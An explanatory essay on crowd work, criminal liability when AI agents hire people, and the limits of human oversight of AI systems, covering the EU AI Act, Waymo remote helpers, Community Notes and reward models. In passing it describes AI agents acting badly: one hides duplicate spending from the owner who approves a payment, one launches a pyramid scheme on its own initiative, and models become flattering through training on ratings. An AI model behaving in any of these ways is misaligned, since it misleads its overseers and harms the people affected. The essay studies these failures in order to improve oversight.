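In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave the name "ghost work" to paid tasks that people do through platforms, out of sight of the customers who benefit. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so the app can't match his selfie to the photograph on file. A worker in Hyderabad compares the two pictures, and her answer determines whether he can keep driving. The driver and his passengers don't know she is involved.

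Companies often describe such workers as a stopgap until the software improves. Gray and Suri argue that the need for them is permanent, because each advance in automation creates new tasks that software can't yet do. The history of data labelling partly supports this, since AI developers who once paid people to label clouds now pay lawyers to write difficult problems. But the new tasks often go to different people, so they don't help a worker who labelled clouds and has no law degree.

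### What each worker can see

Workers and customers may know equally little about each other. Splitting a job into microtasks can hide a harmful purpose from everyone who works on it.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of a stalker who asks an agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to confirm when the target leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the target visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless on its own, and only the agent and the stalker see all the answers together.

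*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a terrorist whose agent pays separate people to do five legal tasks: buy fertilizer, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big sports event will take place, and buy tickets for it.

Telling workers whether a person or a program posted the task would help them only a little. The backpack buyer needs to know about the fertilizer, which even an accurate "AI agent" label wouldn't reveal. A stated purpose would be more useful, but a criminal can invent one. The most reliable check is to have somebody review all of a requester's tasks together.

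The law has a long-standing rule for people who do harm without knowing it. Krook illustrates it with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law treated Saunders as if he had given the apple to the child himself.

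### Who can be held responsible?

Krook applies UK criminal law to several situations in which an agent hires people and a crime results. The main results are as follows.

| Person | Could be guilty | Probably not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| User who deploys the agent | Intended the crime | Gave a lawful instruction and the agent turned to crime |
| Developer | Foresaw the crime and built no safeguards | Built safeguards that the user got around |
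| Worker | Knew the essential facts, or chose not to ask | Had no idea |

The agent can't be guilty because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Krook rejects changing this, partly because punishment would achieve little when a user can start a new copy.

The JURIST commentary says that a prosecutor in the stalking example couldn't pursue the agent and might not be able to pursue the workers or the platform. Dividing the job hides the crime from the workers, but the stalker still gave the instruction and wanted the result, and is just as guilty. On Krook's analysis this is the easy case, and records of the stalker's conversation with the agent could be evidence.

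Krook makes the liability gap look larger than it is. He considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds somebody clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes. Five of those outcomes concern the agent itself, which can never be liable. A victim also needs only one responsible person, and in most of the scenarios there could be one. For example, an anonymous user who intended the crime would be guilty but hard to find.

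The main gap in accountability arises when no person is at fault. Suppose a user tells an agent to make money, and the agent decides on its own to set up a pyramid scheme and hires people who don't realize what they are building. Nobody intended a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen one. The JURIST commentary identifies the same problem, that an agent can write an unlawful instruction its owner never saw and couldn't have predicted.

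Krook would fill this gap by holding users and workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, with no need to prove intent or carelessness. This is reasonable for users, who choose the agent and decide how much money it can spend. It is much harder to justify for workers, because the ticket buyer could not have found out about the fertilizer, however careful they were. Krook's other proposal for workers, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer. It would make a worker liable for letting an agent move a large sum through their bank account without asking why.

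Workers are also the easiest people to find. Krook warns that if the user can't be traced, the police may have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. RentAHuman adds to this imbalance because many listings ask workers to prove who they are, while an agent needs only a name and an email address.

Krook also suggests modelling the law on the UK's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's "keeper". He assumes that a keeper would be liable only if they knew the agent was dangerous, which would excuse most users the first time an agent misbehaved. But the Act requires that knowledge only for ordinary animals, such as dogs. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, has to pay for the damage even if that tiger had always been gentle. Lawmakers who borrowed the idea would have to decide whether to treat agents like ordinary animals or like a dangerous species.

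Krook's tables leave out the platform, even though it may hold the payment records and can see every task an account has posted. The JURIST commentary warns that a platform could escape responsibility through its terms of service. But those terms bind only people who accept them, and the stalker's victim has not accepted them. Legislation protects platforms better. In the EU, for instance, a service that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for illegal ones until it knows about them. A duty to look for suspicious combinations of tasks would therefore probably need a new law, and an agent could still avoid detection by spreading the tasks across several platforms.

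Who must pay the worker is a simpler question. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did. The JURIST commentary therefore goes too far, at least for the United States, when it maintains that no contract law was written for a case where software does the hiring. In practice, though, suing an unknown account holder over a $35 errand would cost the worker far more than $35.

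### What an hour of crowd work pays

The fee per task is a poor guide to hourly pay, because workers also spend time looking for tasks and sometimes do work that the requester rejects. Suppose a worker completes 60 one-minute tasks at ten cents each, spends another 20 seconds finding each task, and has six rejected. The worker earns $5.40 in 80 minutes, or $4.05 an hour, compared with $6 an hour if there were no searching or rejections.

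For *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. The exact figures depend on how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing tasks that the worker never submits.

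The same study found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour. Both figures can be true because the lowest-paying requesters posted far more work. If one requester pays $20 an hour for ten tasks and another pays $2 an hour for 990, the average requester pays $11 an hour, but 99% of the tasks pay $2 an hour. A requester who pays fairly therefore does little to raise the typical worker's income.

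### Rules for automated managers

Pay and protection depend heavily on whether the law counts someone as an employee, and courts disagree about this even for app-based drivers. The JURIST commentary notes that the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that people hired by agents have a stronger case because software specifies their tasks so exactly. But precise instructions alone seem weak evidence of employment, since a customer can tell a decorator exactly which paint to use without becoming the decorator's employer. Uber also set the fares and controlled access to the work over months or years, unlike an agent that hires someone for an hour.

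The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses both employment status and management by software. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed:

- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them.
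- They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend or close an account.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform normally has two weeks to reply.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers can generally rely on them against a private platform only once their own state has done so.

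The directive covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it would not have helped Nate's or Presto's contractors in the Philippines. It is also an awkward fit for AI agents that hire people, because its duties fall on platforms that organize the work. Sites that only display offers are exempt. RentAHuman does more than that, since it arranges for payment to be held and settles disputes, but the agent that gives the instructions and judges the evidence belongs to the client. A platform could therefore follow every rule about its own software without limiting how a client's agent treats workers.

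### Income for people with few other options

Defenders of crowd work reply that nobody has to accept it, and that it offers income to people whom ordinary employers shut out. Workers' own accounts support much of this. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when a serious illness made working from home necessary and few employers allowed it. The work became a full-time job. Others on the platform were single parents, carers and people with disabilities. Gray and Suri also found that many workers valued choosing their hours and tasks.

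Kauffman accepts that the work was flexible but denies having had any meaningful choice. People with no alternative can't easily refuse low pay or bad treatment. Faulty algorithms suspended accounts, requesters rejected finished work in bulk, and Amazon's security system could ban people for sharing an internet address. Family members who both do crowd work normally share an address, though it may look like one person cheating with two accounts.

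Access to the work is also unequal. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up to RentAHuman from Iran and received a reply that its paid tasks were not available there. Workers in other countries under sanctions or with weak banking systems may have trouble collecting their pay. A few dollars from abroad would often make the most difference in these places.

Raising pay could reduce the amount of work available, especially now that a model can label a comment for a tenth of a cent. Platforms can offer other protections without making tasks more expensive to post, such as giving reasons for a suspension, having a person hear the appeal, and giving workers more than a month's notice before the platform closes.

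## How does recruiting a crowd differ from human-in-the-loop oversight?

A crowd worker answers a question the system chose, while an overseer judges the system. The worker can turn down a task but can't stop the system that posted it.

| | Recruiting a crowd | Human-in-the-loop oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The system, when its program needs an answer | The overseer, at any time, or a rule that requires a review |
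| What the person sees | One question and the material that comes with it | The system's decisions and evidence of how well it works |
| Can the person stop the system? | No | Yes |
| How it scales | Thousands of people can answer at once, at a cost that rises with the number of questions | One person can check only so much, so overseers of large systems rely on samples and alarms |
| How it typically fails | Workers share a mistake, or the system never asks about its own | The overseer approves decisions without really checking them |
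| Who is accountable | The requester, who chose the question and acts on the answer | The organization that uses the system, and the overseer for the quality of the review |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something unusual happens, and one "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. All three have authority over the system, so "human-in-the-loop oversight" is often a loose name for any of these roles.

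### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose a second-hand shopping site uses a model to decide whether each of 10,000 new listings a day breaks its rules. The model gets 200 of them, or 2%, wrong. Spending 30 seconds checking each decision would take 83 hours a day, so the site has to choose which decisions people check.

In the crowd design, the model sends its 500 least certain decisions to five workers each, and each worker is right 70% of the time. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors are among those 500 decisions. If the workers err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, as calculated earlier.

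| The model's original decision | Number | Right after the vote | Wrong after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | about 100 | about 20 |
| Right | 380 | about 318 | about 62 |

The vote fixes about 100 errors and creates about 62, for a net reduction of about 38. At ten cents an answer, it costs $250 a day, or about $6.50 per net error removed.

The majority's answer replaces the model's, so about 82 of the 500 decisions will be wrong after the vote, however many were wrong before. If a better model had made only 60 errors among its 500 least certain decisions, the crowd would have added about 22 more. The site can do better by keeping the model's answer unless at least four of the five workers disagree with it. With the original 120 errors, this rule fixes about 63 and creates about 12, which leaves about 52 fewer errors from the same votes.

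Neither rule affects the other 9,500 decisions, which contain 80 errors that nobody sees. An overseer who checks 200 decisions chosen at random from all 10,000 can expect to find four errors. That is far fewer than the crowd removes, but the sample includes decisions the model made with high confidence, so the overseer can estimate the overall error rate. One day's estimate is rough, since four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. A week of similar samples narrows the range to 1.3% to 2.9%.

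The overseer's power to halt the model matters most when something goes badly wrong. Suppose an update makes the model confidently misjudge a whole category of products, and its errors rise to 1,000 a day. The new errors aren't among its least certain decisions, so the crowd still removes only about 38 a day. But the overseer's sample now contains about 20 errors. If the rule is to halt the model whenever a sample contains more than ten errors, the overseer will stop it on the first day more than 99% of the time. The same rule would halt a model that was working normally about once a year.

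The site could use both designs, because the crowd improves individual decisions and the overseer can discover that the model has stopped working properly. These figures assume that the overseer recognizes every error in the sample.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the overseers to:

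- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Answers from a crowd don't meet these requirements. A lender might pay five strangers to say whether a payslip looks genuine. Their answers might be useful, but the strangers couldn't reverse a refusal or stop the scoring program, and they probably wouldn't know that a loan depended on what they said.

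The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it. This resembles buying repeated answers from a crowd, but both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match could do serious harm there.

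Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for job and credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes it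 may therefore never have to comply.

### Overseers who miss mistakes

Article 14 warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

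Effort seems to be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review screens also make correction more work, because a reviewer can accept a decision with one click but must write an explanation to overturn it.

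Automation bias varies in strength. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, people with AI advice mostly kept their original answer, even when the AI was right. They had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer who sees the machine's decision first has no answer of their own to defend. This may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

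On the shopping site, an overseer who notices only half the errors would estimate the model's error rate at 1% instead of 2%. After the bad update, the overseer would count about 10 errors in the sample instead of 20, and would have only about a 40% chance of halting the model on the first day.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that weak oversight can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Many laws let a government agency use an algorithm if a person has some control over the final decision. Green surveyed such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then reduce scrutiny of a faulty algorithm without fixing it, because an official's signature makes the decision look safe. Without that reassurance, the agency would have to defend the algorithm on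 its merits and might not adopt it.

### Testing the overseer

Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, applies similar reasoning to clinical trials. It treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct testing. Heavy workloads, missing information and badly placed approval steps can weaken a review, as automation bias does.

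Such a test could use gold questions, as crowd work does. The shopping site could mix listings it knows the model has misjudged into the overseer's sample and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer catches half, the site can double the estimated error rate. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Catching a planted listing for a banned weapon, for example, would be little evidence that the overseer catches subtle errors.

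Having researchers approve a method before they see the results may also help, because they can't then choose the method that gives the most convenient answer. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science with this order. The study supports the workflow as a whole, but it can't show that the researchers were less biased, because it didn't measure how long they spent on each decision, what they looked at or how much they would have disagreed with one another.

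The shopping site could also hide the model's answer until the overseer has judged the listing, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. Judging each listing independently takes longer than approving an answer, but it is manageable for 200 listings. It would make less sense for someone who had to approve all 10,000.

Employers also need to design the overseer's job, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says people have overlooked. It notes that overseers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. Both need enough time to review each case. A loan officer who has to clear 100 cases an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is too little to read a file, even with training.

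### An AI that calls on people

Oversight usually assumes that people lead and the machine assists. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead tested an AI that ran the job and called on a person when it needed help. They took the idea partly from crowd-powered systems such as VizWiz and partly from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together often did worse than AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people.

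The results cover 32 people, half of whom planned trips and half of whom outlined stories. One was a three-day trip from Las Vegas to Santa Maria for four people on a $3,700 budget. Each person did two comparable tasks with GPT-4o, spending 15 minutes on each. In one task, the person led and asked the AI for help, as with an ordinary chatbot.

In the other, the AI divided the job into steps and assigned each to itself or the person. It asked the person for preferences, creative ideas, permission and choices between good options. To help it decide when to ask, each participant first answered eight questions about their skills, their knowledge and how much they wanted to leave to an AI.

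| Measure | AI calls on the person | Person calls on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Stories' win rate with 20 human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort, stories (lower is easier) | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Travel planning also seemed to take less effort when the AI led, but that difference could be due to chance.

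The results favour letting the AI lead, but the reason is uncertain. In the version where the AI could call on the person, it was also instructed to guide people step by step, encourage them and challenge their ideas, although Tang and colleagues write that the two versions differed only in whether the AI could call on the person. Participants rated the AI's guidance much higher in this version, and some credited the guidance for their better plans. A chatbot that gave the same guidance without taking charge might have done as well.

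Tang and colleagues report no scores for the AI working alone either, so the experiment can't show how much the people's answers improved the plans. They used many questionnaire measures but say they report only significant results, which makes it hard to tell how many measures showed no difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might need less help with the travel constraints.

The experiment tested consulting one person rather than a crowd. That person was also the customer, and a group of strangers cannot know whether a customer would pay more for a comfortable hotel. The experiment did not involve recruiting people, waiting for them or reconciling their answers.

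Participants also kept some authority, because the AI had instructions to get their final approval. But some felt "carried along" by its guidance, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints to give users clearer control. Someone with the formal power to reject a plan may not use it if every earlier step led smoothly to that plan.

### When an agent asks for approval

Many AI agents now ask a person for permission before they spend money or delete files. The person can refuse, which gives them authority over that action. In other respects, they are like a crowd worker, because the agent may choose when to ask and what to show them.

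Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve $35 for someone to collect a parcel. The price is reasonable, so the owner agrees. The agent doesn't mention that it has already paid two other people for the same errand. The owner would have refused if the agent had shown its spending for the whole day instead of just this one payment.

Human-in-the-loop oversight is safer if ordinary software decides which actions need approval and blocks them until a person agrees, because an agent that decides for itself may not recognize a risky action. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, than on drafts that a person can still change.

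Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem, because a person who sees mostly harmless requests has little reason to read them. If 199 of every 200 requests are harmless, someone who always clicks "yes" will be right 99.5% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to "span of control", a term from management research for the number of people one manager can supervise. They argue that organizations need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number depends on the task, since an agent that sorts photographs needs less attention than one that moves money.

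Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question ambiguous instructions and ask a person to verify them. They worry that when agents pass work along a long chain, each will carry out its part without considering whether the request still makes sense. Better questions would help, but a person who only answers agents' questions still depends on an agent noticing the problem. At Andon Market, Luna had let its own attendance policy lapse, so people at Andon Labs had to raise the employee's lateness themselves. Approval requests alone would not have alerted them.

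The person who approves an agent's action may not be the one whose authority the agent is using. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish between the person or institution that gives an agent its goal, the operator who approves its actions, and the people those actions affect. A contractor who approves refunds for a shop might not know the shop's policy or have permission to change it. A takeover button is useful only if somebody knows when to press it, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating one as proof of effective control.

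### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Driverless taxis are the clearest large-scale case of a few people helping many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, it sends the remote staff a question and can use or reject their answer. The staff don't continuously monitor any car.

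Waymo's other figures support this. Seventy people working around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of attention a week, and the cars provided more than 400,000 rides. That is less than two minutes per ride on average, far too little to watch the journey. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of 4,488 cars, so Waymo had at least that many by November 2026. With the same staff, that would be one person for about 64 cars, but Waymo may have hired more people since February.

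These workers are not a crowd, since Waymo chooses and vets them for a continuing job. But like crowd workers, they answer questions the system selects. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) nevertheless described the 70 staff as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis. A reader could easily conclude that somebody was watching each car and would step in if it made a mistake.

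An incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 illustrates the difference. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

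The car had been right to stop, and the person's answer made its behaviour worse. In crowd terms, the system relied on a single vote from someone who could be wrong. The software could reject advice, but that didn't help because the question concerned the fact it was unsure of. A second worker might have caught the mistake, but the car would have waited longer in traffic.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it investigated had refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven had also given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice, which is hard to accept after the Austin incident. Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing about half its remote staff overseas without requiring a US driving licence. That can't be the main explanation for the Austin mistake,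 since the worker was in Michigan.

Counting such help as oversight can hide the fact that nobody is checking the system as a whole. The worker in Michigan saw one question about one bus. If the car's software had wrongly classified the bus as having no active signals, with high confidence, it would not have sent the question, and no remote worker would have learned of the error. A company could double its remote staff and still have nobody looking for such errors. It could also blame the worker for a wrong answer when the larger fault was a design that depended on one person's reply.

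People whom the cars had not asked provided the evidence of a wider problem. Austin's school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, according to the International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo recalled its cars to update their software and said it had finished the update by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents reported to the federal road safety regulator happened after that date, including the one with the worker in Michigan. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars to determine whether the update had worked.

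## Can a crowd do the overseeing?

A crowd can oversee a system only if some rule gives its combined judgement authority over what the system does. The worker who misjudged the school bus in Austin had no such authority and could only answer the car's question. Volunteers in the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, have more power. They write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and the ratings determine which notes the public sees. By December 2025 about 1.3 million people had submitted 184 million ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). AI models now write many of the notes that the volunteers rate.

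### Support from both sides

In an early version of the programme, called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. A group with one political outlook could reach that level by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced it, which predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the overall mean. The rater term, i_u, is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful, and the note term, i_n, is higher for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. Without asking anyone about politics, the program looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings, so people who tend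 to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

X displays a note if the note's own term is at least 0.40 (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026) and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5 (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

Suppose four people rate three notes. Three of the raters lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and one leans right, with a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.5 and the rater terms are all zero.

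| Note | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning rater | Helpful ratings | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes | no | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| B | yes, yes, no | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.33 |
| C | yes, yes, yes | yes | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |

Only note C passes the threshold. Notes A and B have the same number of favourable ratings, but viewpoint alone explains A's. If A's viewpoint is −0.5, the formula predicts 0.5 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 for the left-leaning raters and 0.5 + (1)(−0.5) = 0 for the right-leaning one, so the note term stays at zero. Even with nine left-leaning supporters and one right-leaning critic, which would give A 90% approval and satisfy the old rule, its note term would still be zero.

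Four ratings would be too few in practice, and a note needs about ten to have a chance. This is because the real program penalises large values, and penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints, so it tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint unless the ratings clearly point to something else.

The viewpoint scores in Community Notes mostly reflect politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the scores with estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that they matched the main political divide in each. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress scored on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members scored on the other.

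### Late notes and missing notes

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite a study by other researchers in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note. They also cite a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

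The main weakness is delay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025 the median displayed note reached the public 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an estimate that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts the remaining fifth by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. Corrections also don't seem to change authors' habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts with displayed notes to a similar number whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable difference in what their authors posted later.

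Most notes never appear. Of those that called a post misleading, X displayed 12%, raters rejected 3%, and raters reached no verdict on the other 85%, either because too few people rated them or because only one side supported them. Politics makes agreement harder. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. It displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

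Under the rule, the program can't tell a true correction that one side dislikes from a partisan attack, because both get the same ratings. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives the example of a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. People and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on widely read posts repeating it, and when DiResta checked, about 2% had enough agreement to appear. A post may lack a note because the crowd couldn't agree, so a missing note isn't a sign that the post is accurate.

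### Models write and people decide

Since September 2025, anyone who passes X's checks has been able to connect an AI model that proposes notes. X tells raters that these notes are AI-written and uses the same rule as for human-written notes to decide which ones appear. In a newer feature, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X's model Grok drafts a note and then revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions.

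The ratings also limit how many notes each AI writer can submit a day. X scores a writer by subtracting its rejected notes from its displayed notes and dividing by its total notes. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. Together, raters can therefore slow the whole system, which a crowd of paid labellers can't do, but they have less control than an overseer who can stop it. Raters see one note at a time, X sets the thresholds, and raters who notice a worrying pattern can't suspend the writer, even as a group.

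AI writers quickly became dominant on Community Notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, which described the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But the largest AI writer belongs to X's own Community Notes team and runs under several accounts. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. X therefore drafts about half the notes its users see, although it can't publish them without the raters' agreement.

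Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on how they are compared. In R Street Institute's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but AI writers could choose only from posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. So raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but the twofold difference in R Street's data probably overstates the AI writers' advantage.

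Raters who marked an AI note as unhelpful most often complained that the post didn't need one. In one case, a model correctly explained where a meme character came from without noticing that the post was a joke. People still cover subjects the models miss. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI-proposed note.

The quota gives writers a reason to avoid contentious subjects. DiResta's bot, built to correct election rumours, began writing about health as well because it needed more successes. Raters liked its notes on topics such as the causes of body odour but reacted badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe. X's own writer does more to anticipate raters' reactions. Its developers trained it on past ratings, it discards drafts that a model predicts people will reject, and it can delete a note after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but the system also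 learns what raters approve of, which may differ from what is true.

### Ratings that train a model

Developers of chatbots have long used people's judgements in a similar way. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

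1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If 73% of raters prefer A, its score should be 1 higher than B's. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

A small group of raters can have a large effect on a model. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Such raters influence everything the model later writes, but they have no authority over it. They can't stop its release, and they may never see what it learned from them.

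Training can also magnify a slight bias. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. The reward model learns to score the confident answer 0.2 higher, and training the chatbot to maximize that score can make it sound confident every time. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of 55% more precise, because the raters' errors are correlated.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of answers and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

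OpenAI encountered this problem with ordinary users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had led GPT-4o to flatter people. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the larger group of users in a trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it.

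### Judging work beyond one's own ability

Raters are at a greater disadvantage when they couldn't have produced the answer themselves. Researchers study this by choosing questions that a model answers better than the participants but worse than experts. Participants try to answer them with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to grade the results. Bowman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using exam questions and questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people without help.

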